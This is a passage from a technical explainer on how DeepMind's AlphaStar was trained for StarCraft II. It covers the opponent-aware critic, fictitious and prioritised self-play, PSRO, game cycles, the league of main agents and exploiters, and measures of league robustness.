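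### A critic that sees both sides

During training, the critic receives the opponent's observations as well as the agent's own, but the policy never receives the opponent's. DeepMind (2019) described the earlier version of AlphaStar as having a "centralised value baseline", a term that usually refers to a critic with information from more than one player.

Suppose an agent expands early without scouting, and half of its opponents are preparing a rush. It wins 20% of its games against a rush and 80% of the others. A critic given only the agent's observations predicts 0 in both cases, so every loss has an advantage (the result minus the prediction) of −1, even if the agent defended as well as it could. A critic also given information about what the opponent is doing predicts −0.6 against a rush and +0.6 otherwise. A loss to a rush then has an advantage of only −0.4, and a successful defence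 has one of +1.6, compared with +0.4 for a win against an opponent who did not rush. The variance of the advantages falls from 1 to 0.64, which makes it easier to identify the actions that affected the result.

This does not leak hidden information into the policy. The policy chooses its action from *s* and *z* alone, so if *b* is any prediction made before the action, its average contribution to the update is

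Σ π(*a* | *s*, *z*) ∇ log π(*a* | *s*, *z*) *b* = *b* ∇ Σ π(*a* | *s*, *z*) = 0,

where the sums run over all actions. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Subtracting a better-informed prediction makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Once training is over, AlphaStar no longer needs the critic. The full network has 139 million weights, but playing requires only 55 million of them.

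The policy must still act without knowing what the opponent is doing, so it can learn to defend against a rush only when it has seen signs of one or when rushes are common enough to justify a precaution. In the design that Liu and colleagues rebuilt, the critic combines the output of the agent's memory with a summary of the opponent's situation. It can therefore learn that a rush is less dangerous once the agent has spotted it. If it does, a scouting trip that discovers the rush immediately raises the critic's value estimate, and training can reward the trip without waiting for the end of the game.

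An agent that has not scouted effectively has to guess its opponent's strategy, based on how often it faced each strategy in training. How much caution is worthwhile therefore also depends on how often its training opponents used each one.

### How much each part added

To test these components, Vinyals and colleagues trained Protoss agents on one map against a fixed set of opponents, so that changes in the opponents could not affect the comparison. The opponents were the first ten Protoss league exploiters from the full training run, and the agents faced each one equally often. League exploiters train to find strategies the other agents handle badly.

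With V-trace alone, an agent won 49% of its games on average. Adding TD(λ) for the critic raised this to 73%, and adding UPGO raised it to 82%. The larger gain came from TD(λ), which leaves out a correction that is right in theory. This supports DeepMind's view that the correction discards too much information when the action space is this large.

Giving the critic the opponent's observations mattered even more. The complete algorithm won 82% of its games with them and only 22% without them. Without them, an agent with V-trace, TD(λ) and UPGO did far worse than one with V-trace alone and a critic that saw both sides. Hidden information evidently makes it hard to learn from results, as well as making the game hard to play.

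All of these figures are win rates against the ten opponents the agents trained against. They measure how well an agent learned to beat those opponents within a limited amount of training, not how it would do against new ones.

### A best response to the opponents supplied

Leaving aside the KL penalty and the rewards for following *z*, the algorithm tries to maximise

Σ *q*(*B*) × (expected result against *B*),

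where *q*(*B*) is the share of training games against opponent *B*. The policy that achieves the maximum is the best response to that mixture. AlphaStar only approximates it, since the algorithm improves the current policy in small steps and may never try a better strategy that is very different. An 82% win rate could be close to the best possible result against those ten opponents or well short of it.

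Even an exact best response guarantees nothing against an opponent with a share of zero, because that opponent does not appear in the sum. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) makes the same point about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One stage of its training looked for a policy that beat the existing one, but such a policy was not guaranteed an advantage against other strategies. Only solving the game exactly would fully fix this, and that is computationally impossible.

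A strategy can also appear in training too rarely for an agent to learn to counter it. Suppose that sending a worker to check for enemy buildings hidden near the base lowers an agent's win rate by one percentage point against ordinary opponents, but raises it by 40 points against opponents who do hide buildings there. Checking raises the agent's overall win rate only if those opponents make up more than 1/41, or about 2.4%, of the training games. If their share is 1%, the agent wins more often by not checking, and a human who hides buildings in every game can exploit that. The agent would learn to check if it met such opponents more often in training.

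## Choosing opponents: self-play, fictitious self-play and prioritised sampling

DeepMind tried four ways of choosing an agent's opponents: playing its current self (self-play), playing all past versions equally often, playing past versions more often the harder they are to beat, and combining that last method with self-play. Playing all past versions equally often produced the weakest agent in DeepMind's experiment, although the theory of small games favours that method.

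### Rock-paper-scissors with and without a memory

In self-play, an agent that starts with rock switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, each time forgetting how to beat an opponent it used to beat.

In *fictitious play*, a player responds as if the opponent picked at random from all its past choices. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949) studied such methods for solving games, and a 1951 paper made fictitious play widely known. *Fictitious self-play* (FSP) applies the idea to a learning agent by training it against a uniform mixture of all its past versions.

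Suppose such an agent always finds the exact best response and also starts on rock. The record is all rock, so it plays paper. Now the record is half rock and half paper. Paper would earn ½ against it on average and scissors 0, so the agent stays with paper. Only after three rounds of paper does scissors become the better reply. (When two options tie, the agent here keeps its current one.)

| Rounds | Choice | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
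|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |

The choices still rotate, but each run of the same choice is longer than the last, and each switch gains less against the record of past choices. The average slowly approaches the equilibrium of one third for each option. Exploitability first falls to 0.1 after 60 rounds and to 0.01 after about 6,600.

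The average of the self-play sequence also approaches one third each, but only because the three options are symmetrical. If a win with rock counted double, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter each. Self-play would still play each option a third of the time, while fictitious play would approach the new proportions.

However, only the average of past choices converges. The newest choice is always a single option, which an opponent can beat every time. To benefit from the guarantee, DeepMind would have had to draw a past version at random before each game, but it entered one trained network per race on Battle.net. The difference matters less in StarCraft II, where one network can scout and adapt, but the theory of fictitious play gives no guarantee for the newest network alone.

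### What Robinson proved

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. As the number of rounds grows, the most an opponent can win against either player's average strategy approaches the value of the game.

Robinson considered long stretches of play. If every option is a best response at some point in a stretch, no option can be far ahead of the others by the end, because each was recently the best and scores change by a limited amount per round. A player therefore has little to gain by switching. If some option is never a best response during the stretch, the players are effectively playing a smaller game without it. Robinson used induction, so the theorem could be assumed to hold for smaller games.

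The zero-sum condition is essential. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, recalls that Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game with three options per player in which the averages never settle. One-on-one StarCraft II is zero-sum, because one player's win is the other's loss, but it lacks three other features of Robinson's setting.

Robinson's players always find the best reply, whereas AlphaStar's learning algorithm only approximates it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that fictitious play can tolerate approximate responses, but nobody knows how far AlphaStar's responses were from the best ones.

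Robinson's argument implies that exploitability shrinks at least as fast as *t* to the power −1/(*m* + *n* − 2), where *t* is the number of rounds and the players have *m* and *n* options, each a complete plan for every situation that could arise. According to *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020), even noughts and crosses has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ of these, too many for the bound to be useful.

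In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a much faster rate, *t*^(−1/2), in games of any size. It achieves this rate in rock-paper-scissors, where cutting exploitability by a factor of ten took roughly a hundred times as many rounds. But *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved the conjecture for the case where an adversary decides every tie. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) then gave a game with ten options and no ties after the first round in which fictitious play converges only at *t*^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed games with a rate of *t*^(−1/*k*) for every whole number *k* from 2 upwards. The game for *k* = 8 has 76 options, and halving exploitability takes 256 times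 as many rounds. These games were specially built, and convergence may be faster in StarCraft II, but no general theorem guarantees it will be fast.

The convergence guarantee applies only as the number of rounds approaches infinity. AlphaStar's league saved almost 900 frozen copies of its agents. If each copy counts as a round, that is fewer rounds than it takes to reach an exploitability of 0.01 in rock-paper-scissors.

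### Playing the hard opponents more often

FSP also wastes games. After weeks of training, an agent beats most of its early versions nearly every time and learns almost nothing from doing so again. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which samples past versions according to how the agent currently does against them. If *A* is the learning agent and 𝒞 the set of candidates, the probability of drawing opponent *B* is

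*f*(P[*A* beats *B*]) / Σ *f*(P[*A* beats *C*]),

where the sum runs over all *C* in 𝒞. The function *f* turns a win rate *x* into a weight. DeepMind used two versions:

*f*_hard(*x*) = (1 − *x*)^*p* and *f*_var(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*).

The first, *f*_hard, favours opponents that beat the agent, and a larger *p* makes the preference stronger. The second favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. If the agent beats three past versions 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, *f*_hard with *p* = 2 gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.07, gives them about 1%, 23% and 76% of the games.

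| Agent's win rate | FSP | *f*_hard, *p* = 1 | *f*_hard, *p* = 2 | *f*_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

DI-engine, the open-source library, uses a squared weighting for its main agents.

The effect is largest when there is one dangerous opponent among many easy ones. Suppose an agent has 100 past opponents and beats 99 of them 90% of the time, but the last only 10% of the time. FSP plays that opponent in 1% of games, while *f*_hard with *p* = 2 plays it in 45%. The share falls to 20% once the agent wins half of its games against that opponent, and returns to 1% once it wins 90% of them. In the earlier example of buildings hidden near the base, an agent learned to check for them only if they appeared in more than about 2.4% of its games. FSP would play a single opponent that hid buildings this way less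 often than that, while PFSP would play it much more often.

An opponent that the agent always beats gets a weight of zero under *f*_hard. If the weights were fixed, the agent would probably forget how to beat that opponent. But the league keeps re-estimating win rates, so the opponent returns to training if the agent's win rate against it falls.

### Average results and worst cases

Vinyals and colleagues describe *f*_hard as a smooth approximation of *max-min* optimisation, which maximises the agent's worst result, whereas FSP maximises its average result. A short calculation shows why. Let *x_B* be the agent's probability of beating *B*, and ignore draws. Each game against *B* pushes the policy in the direction that raises *x_B*, so sampling with *f*_hard gives an overall push proportional to

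Σ (1 − *x_B*)^*p* ∇*x_B* = −1/(*p* + 1) × ∇ Σ (1 − *x_B*)^(*p*+1).

The agent is thus reducing the sum of its loss rates, each raised to the power *p* + 1. With *p* = 0, this is the plain sum used in fictitious self-play (FSP). As *p* grows, the largest loss rate dominates the sum, until only the opponent that beats the agent most often matters.

For example, one policy might beat three opponents 90%, 90% and 30% of the time, while another beats each of them 65% of the time. The first ranks higher under FSP because its average win rate is 70%. With *p* = 2, the second ranks higher under *f*_hard because it has no bad match-up, and its cubed loss rates sum to 0.129, compared with 0.345 for the first.

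In a zero-sum game, the policy with the best worst-case result is an equilibrium policy, so it is a sensible target for an agent that should be hard to exploit. But the worst case here covers only the frozen players in the league.

Concentrating on the hardest opponents can also leave an agent with no successes to learn from, because it may lose every game. *f*_var avoids this, and DeepMind used it for main agents that were struggling and for the main exploiters, agents that train only to beat the main agents. Its formula, *x*(1 − *x*), is the variance of a result that is a win with probability *x*. In the Elo model, it is also proportional to how much the win rate rises when the agent gets slightly stronger. That rise is about 25 times as large against an equal opponent as against one the agent already beats 99% of the time. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo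 and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason self-play suits games such as chess: the opponent improves along with the agent, so the learning signal never fades.

### A high rating and a good memory

Vinyals and colleagues compared the methods using the same small setting and test opponents as in their experiment on human data. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against its past versions and averaged it over the course of training.

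| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (FSP) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions by difficulty (PFSP) | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play is rated almost as high as the combination, but its memory score is the lowest of the four by more than 20 points. FSP scores well on memory, but its rating is 376 Elo points below self-play's, a gap about as large as the gain from adding the KL penalty in the experiment with human data. DeepMind had also found in earlier work that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents.

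FSP probably did worse because it learns slowly. It spends most of its games on old, weak versions of the agent, and the training budget was limited. It might have caught up with a thousand times as many steps, as Robinson's theorem would suggest, but the experiment was too short to test this. PFSP recovers 130 Elo points by skipping the easiest games, though it still trains only against past versions. Replacing half of the self-play games with PFSP did not reduce strength and raised the lowest win rate by 25 percentage points.

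The memory figures compare each agent with its own earlier versions, so the 69% for FSP means only that it reliably beats earlier versions of a weak agent. The three highest figures are too close together to rank. The 46% for self-play means that, on average over training, the agent was roughly even with the earlier version it did worst against. StarCraft II, at least as these agents played it, is therefore much less cyclic than rock-paper-scissors, where an agent loses every game to the version it has forgotten.

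Vinyals and colleagues also compared PFSP and FSP as whole populations, letting each side choose its best mixture of saved agents. PFSP produced the stronger population and the less exploitable solution. Exploitability was measured only against agents in the experiment, not against newly trained opponents or humans.

### One procedure behind many methods

Lanctot and colleagues had already shown that self-play and fictitious play are settings of a single procedure, which they called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). It starts with one policy and repeats four steps:

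1. Play all the policies collected so far against one another and record the results in a table.
2. From the table, calculate a mixture of policies to use as the opponent.
3. Train a new policy against that mixture by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new policy to the collection.

The methods differ only in the second step. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a form of self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the recorded table as the mixture gives *double oracle*, an older algorithm.

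Double oracle solves rock-paper-scissors quickly. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper, so it adds scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, and the algorithm stops because no reply does better. With exact best responses, it reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, because at each step it either adds an improvement or has already found an equilibrium. In the worst case, as here, it has to add every strategy, which is infeasible for StarCraft II.

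This guarantee does not extend to PSRO with neural networks, which Lanctot and colleagues tested in small grid-world games and poker. In those tests, agents that learned only alongside one another overfitted to their training partners, and did so more as they could see less of their surroundings. Lanctot and colleagues also warned that responses to an equilibrium may fail in parts of the game that no equilibrium strategy reaches. An opponent can lead the agent into those parts by playing in an inferior but unusual way. To counter this, they gave every policy in the collection a minimum share of the training games.

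Vinyals and colleagues present league training as related to PSRO, but with its own way of choosing opponents, which combines PFSP with exploiter agents. Researchers are still developing PSRO; *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), for example, uses large language models to generate the new policies.

### Splitting a game into ranking and cycles

An agent's rating can rise while it forgets how to beat earlier opponents, because a rating captures only part of how agents perform against each other. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a *transitive* part and a *cyclic* part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the result of a match is the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole population.

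In an example with three agents, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives results of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average (rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |

The ratings predict that A beats B by 0.1, B beats C by 0.1 and A beats C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions from the results leaves a rock-paper-scissors cycle, with 0.3 for A over B, 0.3 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. A has the highest rating but loses to C, which has the lowest. An Elo table would not show this cycle, because one number per agent can represent only the transitive part of the results.

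The theorem holds for every such game, but the split depends on which agents are included in the average. Adding several copies of B to the population raises A's rating, although A plays no differently. Balduzzi and colleagues also stress that a finite sample cannot rule out cycles, because an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has found.

Their experiments used two games about dividing limited resources, Colonel Blotto and a version of Lotto, and no theorem backs the results. Responding to the equilibrium worked about as well as responding to all past agents equally, and both far outperformed the final self-play agent. The full set of agents produced by self-play slightly beat both methods in Blotto. The best method trained each agent only against opponents it already beat or tied.

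That is the opposite of *f*_hard, and Balduzzi and colleagues argue against training agents on their weaknesses. If rock trains against paper, it becomes more like scissors. If all three train this way, they move towards the middle and the population loses its variety. The middle is also the equilibrium, so a single agent that should have no bad match-ups should move there, while a population meant to supply varied opponents should stay spread out. DeepMind used *f*_hard to make its main agents robust and relied on the exploiters and the human data for much of the variety.

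### Where the cycles are

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone, but many ways to play at a middling level. If so, an agent needs its most varied opponents in the middle of its development and fewer later on. Starting from human replays would also help, because training could begin above the widest part.

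Czarnecki and colleagues proved only that enormous cycles exist. If two players can each send *n* bits of information through their moves while either can still win, it is possible to build 2^*n* strategies with any pattern of wins and losses among them. Each strategy encodes its number in its opening moves, reads the opponent's number, looks up which of the two is supposed to win, and helps produce that result. For ten minutes of a modern video game such as StarCraft, the researchers put *n* at 36,000 or more, assuming that the players can meet and watch each other make 60 small moves a second. No sensible player would use such strategies, and their existence does not show that cycles are most common at middling skill or that they become rare near the top.

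Czarnecki and colleagues found evidence for the shape in small board games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. They created about 1,000 agents per game by varying how far ahead a search program looked, and included some that tried to lose. They calculated the equilibrium of all the agents, removed those that took part in it, and repeated the process with the rest. The resulting groups, which they call *Nash clusters*, were largest at middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

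The evidence is weaker for StarCraft II. Czarnecki and colleagues used the 900 agents from AlphaStar's league, and they acknowledge that the result describes the league's training more than the game. The early agents look as if they would lose to any opponent because all the later agents trained to beat them, and cycles appear once the exploiters join.

Even if the spinning top is accurate, a strong agent can still lose to a weaker strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a higher Nash cluster does at least as well as a lower one when each side plays its best mixture, but individual strategies in the lower cluster can beat ones in the higher. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, a clumsy version of paper that beats rock 70% of the time and always loses to scissors and ordinary paper. It loses on average to an even mixture of the original three moves, so it belongs to a lower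 cluster, but it usually beats a player who always chooses rock. Similarly, a main agent that has settled on a narrow style can lose to an opponent that is much less skilled overall.

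## The league: main agents and exploiters

PFSP gives a main agent practice against the opponents it loses to most often, but only if the league contains them. Agents trained to beat every opponent seldom become specialists at beating one. DeepMind therefore added exploiters, agents with the narrower task of finding strategies that other agents handle badly.

### Why all-round agents miss flaws

An agent's usual play might, for example, beat one main agent 50% of the time and the rest of the league 70% of the time. An early rush might beat that main agent, which builds its defences late, 80% of the time, but beat the others only 30% of the time. Switching to the rush would raise the agent's win rate by 30 percentage points against the vulnerable opponent and lower it by 40 against everyone else. The agent would win more games overall only if the vulnerable opponent accounted for more than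 4/7 (57%) of its games, which is very unlikely in a league of hundreds of players. With reinforcement learning, an agent that played the whole league would therefore learn to avoid the rush, while one that played only the vulnerable opponent would learn to use it.

A player has to commit to an early rush before scouting can reveal much, and the network's input includes the opponent's race but not its identity. So even a skilled all-rounder that kept both strategies would have little information for judging when a rush would work.

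DeepMind compared the exploiters to friends who help a human player train by exposing that player's flaws, rather than by trying to beat every possible opponent. An exploiter's strategy can have an obvious counter, since DeepMind never meant to enter exploiters on Battle.net. The strategy is useful if the main agents learn to counter it.

### The three roles

Every agent in the league learned from wins and losses in the same way. According to Vinyals and colleagues, the three types differed only in whom they played, when the league saved a copy of them, and how likely they were to be reset to the supervised policy.

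| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against forgotten main players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their past versions if it wins too rarely | All past players, by PFSP |
| Saves a copy | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps |
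| Reset to the supervised policy | Never | After every save | 25% chance after every save |

At about 50,000 steps per second, 2 × 10⁹ steps take roughly 11 hours and 4 × 10⁹ steps roughly 22.

For *main agents*, self-play means playing the latest main agents of all three races, so the Protoss agent also plays the current Terran and Zerg agents. The 15% share guards against old problems coming back. In one implementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, the code first looks for past main exploiters that the agent beats less than about 30% of the time. If there are none, it looks for past main players that the agent beats less than about 70% of the time. If there are none of those either, the games go to self-play. AlphaStar did the same, so its self-play share could rise from 35% to 50%.

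After a reset, a *main exploiter* plays like the supervised policy, and a well-trained main agent beats it nearly every time, so it has almost no wins to learn from. When its win rate is below 20%, it therefore plays half of its games against past versions of the main agents, chosen with the PFSP weighting that favours evenly matched opponents. As it improves, it moves on to newer versions.

DeepMind's pseudocode seems to differ in places from the published text. Liu and colleagues used both to build their small-scale copy. They switch a main exploiter to past versions when it wins less than 10% of its games, and they use 4 × 10⁹ steps as an example timeout for every type of agent.

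*League exploiters* look for weaknesses that the whole league shares. They play only frozen players, and no agent trains specifically to exploit them. A league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset at each save, so it goes through four saves on average before it starts over. That is about two days of training if every save comes at the timeout, which gives it longer to develop a strategy than a main exploiter has.

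Resetting exploiters to the supervised policy keeps their search broad, because that policy can play many human strategies. Without resets, an exploiter might keep refining a rush that no longer works. Vinyals and colleagues found that exploiters rapidly tried different combinations of units, unlike the main agents. A main agent has to accumulate defences, and resetting it would erase them.

### One exploit, from discovery to defence

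Halfway through training, the Protoss main agent might respond slowly to a cannon rush, in which an opponent secretly builds Photon Cannons, a defensive structure, next to the agent's base.

A newly reset main exploiter will occasionally try the rush, because humans do. Those games go better than its others, so training makes the rush more likely. This process can miss a strategy that is too rare in human replays for the exploiter ever to try, or one that needs more practice than the exploiter gets before its next reset. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte et al., 2024) points out that finding a counter-strategy also becomes harder as the main agents improve.

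Their remedy is to reward the exploiter before the game ends, with a small bonus at each step where the main agent's own value estimates indicate that the main agent is doing badly. This sped up learning in noughts and crosses and in Connect Four. However, the estimates may be wrong in exactly the positions where the main agent is exploitable. In Connect Four, an exploiter failed to learn when trained only on the evaluations of an opponent that looked just three moves ahead.

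The main agent trains against current main agents and frozen players, so it does not face the rush until the league has saved the exploiter. An exploit that works against just one race will not pass the 70% test, which covers all three main agents, but the league still saves the exploiter at the timeout. The rush can still be lost if the exploiter discovers it early in its run and later drops it for a better air attack, because the saved copy will mostly play the air attack.

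Once the copy is in the league, PFSP often selects it as an opponent for the main agent. For example, suppose the league has 400 players, including 60 past main exploiters, and the main agent beats the new copy 20% of the time and every other player 90% of the time. With squared weights and DI-engine's rule for the 15% share, the copy appears in about 15% of the main agent's games. It appears much less often if many other players are equally hard to beat, because PFSP divides the same games among them.

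The main agent now meets the rush often enough to learn a defence, such as sending a worker around its base early and attacking any buildings it finds. As its win rate against the new player rises to 60%, the share of its games played against that player falls to about 2%. The pressure to improve therefore fades, even though the agent still loses 40% of these games and a human who knows about the weakness can rush every time.

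The defence may also be too specific. A frozen player never adapts, so the main agent can learn a response that works only against the way that player places its buildings. Liu describes a Battle.net game in which AlphaStar's final Protoss agent faced a cannon rush and attacked the buildings with its workers, a defence it had evidently learned. Its opponent had put two Pylons in a narrow space with a Cannon inside them. The workers split up, failed to destroy the Cannon before it was finished, and AlphaStar lost. Liu suggests that more training might reduce the problem, but argues that the agent had not learned what matters most in defending against this rush. One game can't show how often the defence failed, or whether the league had ever contained a similar layout.

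Repairing such a gap would require another exploiter to discover the variation and the whole process to repeat. A main exploiter that always ran to its timeout would complete about one search a day. At that rate, the three main exploiters would have made roughly 130 searches over the whole run, plus any extra ones that followed early successes. The league exploiters added many more, but the total is small for a game with so many possible strategies.

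### Size and cost of the league

The league trained 12 agents at once: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each used 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, for 44 days, for a total of 384 TPUs. Half of each agent's TPUs chose actions in its training games and the other half updated its network. Each agent's training ran 16,000 games at a time on about 4,200 ordinary processor cores, which made 192,000 simultaneous games across the league. Three quarters of the computing power went to the exploiters, which would never play on Battle.net.

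A central program, the coordinator, arranged the matches, reset the exploiters and estimated how often each player beat every other. By the end there were almost 900 players, or about 400,000 pairings. Extra machines played evaluation games to keep the estimates up to date. PFSP uses these estimates to choose opponents, so if they overstate how often a main agent beats a player that rushes, the agent will play too few games against that player.

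The number of players also roughly indicates how often the exploiters succeeded. Vinyals and colleagues report that a main agent's 40th copy appeared on day 20, which implies a copy every 12 hours and about 264 copies from the three main agents over the whole run. Exploiters that trained at the same speed and always ran to their timeouts would have added about 660 more. The total of 924 is already slightly above the reported figure, and early saves would have raised it further. If the published timeouts are right, most exploiters apparently ran out of time before reaching their 70% target. Some may have trained more slowly, in which case early saves could have been more common. The target was also very hard for league exploiters to reach, because falling short against a single player was enough to miss it.

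### Comparing whole leagues

An Elo rating describes one agent. To compare leagues, Vinyals and colleagues used *relative population performance* (RPP), the expected result when each league plays its equilibrium mixture of agents against the other. If *Pᵢⱼ* is the probability that agent *i* of league A beats agent *j* of league B, and *p* and *q* are the two leagues' equilibrium mixtures, then

RPP = Σ *pᵢ* *Pᵢⱼ* *qⱼ*,

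where the sum runs over all pairs of agents. Here is an example with made-up win rates for A's agents:

| | Against B1 | Against B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 70% | 50% |
| A2 | 40% | 80% |
| A3 | 10% | 10% |

League A should play A1 two thirds of the time and A2 one third. It then wins 60% of its games whichever agent B chooses. If B plays its two agents equally often, neither A1 nor A2 can win more than 60%, so these mixes are the equilibrium and the RPP is 60%. The average of all six entries is only 43%, because it counts the weak agent A3, which A would never use. If B adds an agent that beats A1 and A2 70% of the time and A3 90% of the time, B can play it in every game. A's RPP then halves to 30%, because none of A's agents does better than that against the new one.

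Vinyals and colleagues then trained a league of main agents only, added main exploiters, and finally added league exploiters as well.

| League | Main agents' Elo | RPP |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by 284 Elo points in all, with each kind contributing a similar amount. A lead of that size means winning 67% or 76% of games, depending on which of two approximate conversion formulas is used. The RPP figures differ far more than the ratings, which suggests that a league without exploiters has large gaps that its agents' ratings don't reveal. Vinyals and colleagues don't specify in the caption which opposing population each RPP percentage refers to, so the order of the three leagues is more informative than the exact values.

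However, RPP measures the league as a whole rather than the main agent that DeepMind would enter on Battle.net. Exploiters belong to the population and can be part of its equilibrium mixture, so adding a specialist that beats rival leagues' agents can raise a league's RPP even if its main agents remain as exploitable as before. The Elo gain is better evidence about the main agents because it comes from their own games. But 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from the full training run, so main agents that had trained against league exploiters may have been better prepared for the test.

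The experiment also used the same small setting as the tests of human data, with its limit of 10¹⁰ steps. If the timeouts were the same as in the full run, a main exploiter that never reached its target had time for only two and a half searches. The effect of exploiters over the full 44-day run could have been larger or smaller. Vinyals and colleagues also didn't report a league with league exploiters but no main exploiters, so the separate contribution of each type is unknown. Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent found that giving exploiters specific goals made them better at finding weaknesses, so exploiters can probably do better than AlphaStar's did.

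### The January 2019 league

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018 came from an earlier league without these fixed roles. DeepMind described that league in January 2019. It trained only Protoss agents and ran for 14 days, with 16 TPUs per agent. New agents branched off from existing ones, and the old versions stayed in the league as frozen opponents.

In the earlier league, each agent had its own objective. One might have to beat a particular competitor, while another had to beat a range of competitors and build more of a certain unit. DeepMind adjusted these objectives during training. The objectives encouraged variety directly, because an agent rewarded for building a particular aircraft has a reason to keep practising with it through early losses. The later league had no individual objectives, was fully automated, and started only from supervised agents rather than using agents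 from previous experiments.

Early in the January league, agents favoured quick, risky rushes with Photon Cannons or invisible Dark Templars. Later agents abandoned these rushes, which makes sense if the rest of the league has learned to stop them. But new agents then face them mainly from frozen copies of earlier agents, which may use them less skilfully than a human specialist would.

The two leagues also differed in how DeepMind chose agents to play humans. For the December matches, it drew agents from the league's equilibrium mixture, the combination that other members of the league could exploit least. It never used the same agent twice, so a human in a five-game match could not learn one agent's habits and exploit them in the next game. MaNa noticed "different strategies across almost every game".

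On Battle.net, the final AlphaStar used a single network for each race, so an opponent who met the Protoss agent twice faced the same policy both times. However, DeepMind wanted each network to contain many strategies, and the agent's actions still involved some chance.

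## Stability as measured inside the league

Vinyals and colleagues offer four pieces of evidence that league training was stable. Recent players dominated the league's equilibrium, newer main agents beat older ones, the main agents improved against opponents from outside the league, and the main exploiters' ratings fell. They conclude that the main agents "grew increasingly robust" and that training did not cycle or regress. This is strong evidence against cycling, but it is much less relevant to whether the agents could be exploited.

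### The equilibrium among the league's players

Players dropped out of the equilibrium mixture quickly. For example, the league saved the 40th copy of a main agent on day 20. The copy entered the mixture that day and left five days later, once newer players completely dominated it.

In those five days the main agent saved about ten newer copies. None of them beat every other player in the league. If one had, the equilibrium would have consisted of that copy alone, but player 40 kept a share of it. Progress came from overlapping groups of recent players, some of whom beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

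Even an old player with a low weight can regularly beat a recent one. Suppose the equilibrium is an even mixture of three recent players, and an old player beats one of them 70% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. The old player wins only 43% of its games against the mixture, so it gets no weight. A recent player's individual weaknesses matter because DeepMind entered a single network per race on Battle.net, not a mixture.

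DeepMind had published the same kind of evidence for the earlier league in January 2019. The newest of its roughly 600 competitors had the most weight, which the announcement called "continual progress against all previous competitors". MaNa beat a prototype that had trained against that league for seven days, but his win doesn't contradict the claim because he was not one of the previous competitors.

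### Wins, losses and cycles

Vinyals and colleagues also played all the league's players against one another and recorded the win rates in a *payoff matrix*, a table with a row and a column for each player. The analysis took about 130 million games. If they were spread evenly, each pairing played about 330 games, enough to estimate most win rates to within a few percentage points.

In the published part of the matrix, which covers Protoss against Protoss, newer main agents consistently beat older main agents and exploiters. This is good evidence against forgetting, but main agents play at least half of their training games against past players, so the matrix mostly tests them on opponents they have already practised against.

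To look for cycles, the researchers counted groups of three players in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at least 70% of the time. Czarnecki and colleagues describe a quick way to count such groups. Let *M* be a table with a 1 wherever the row player beats the column player and a 0 everywhere else. Then

number of cycles = trace(*M*³) / 3,

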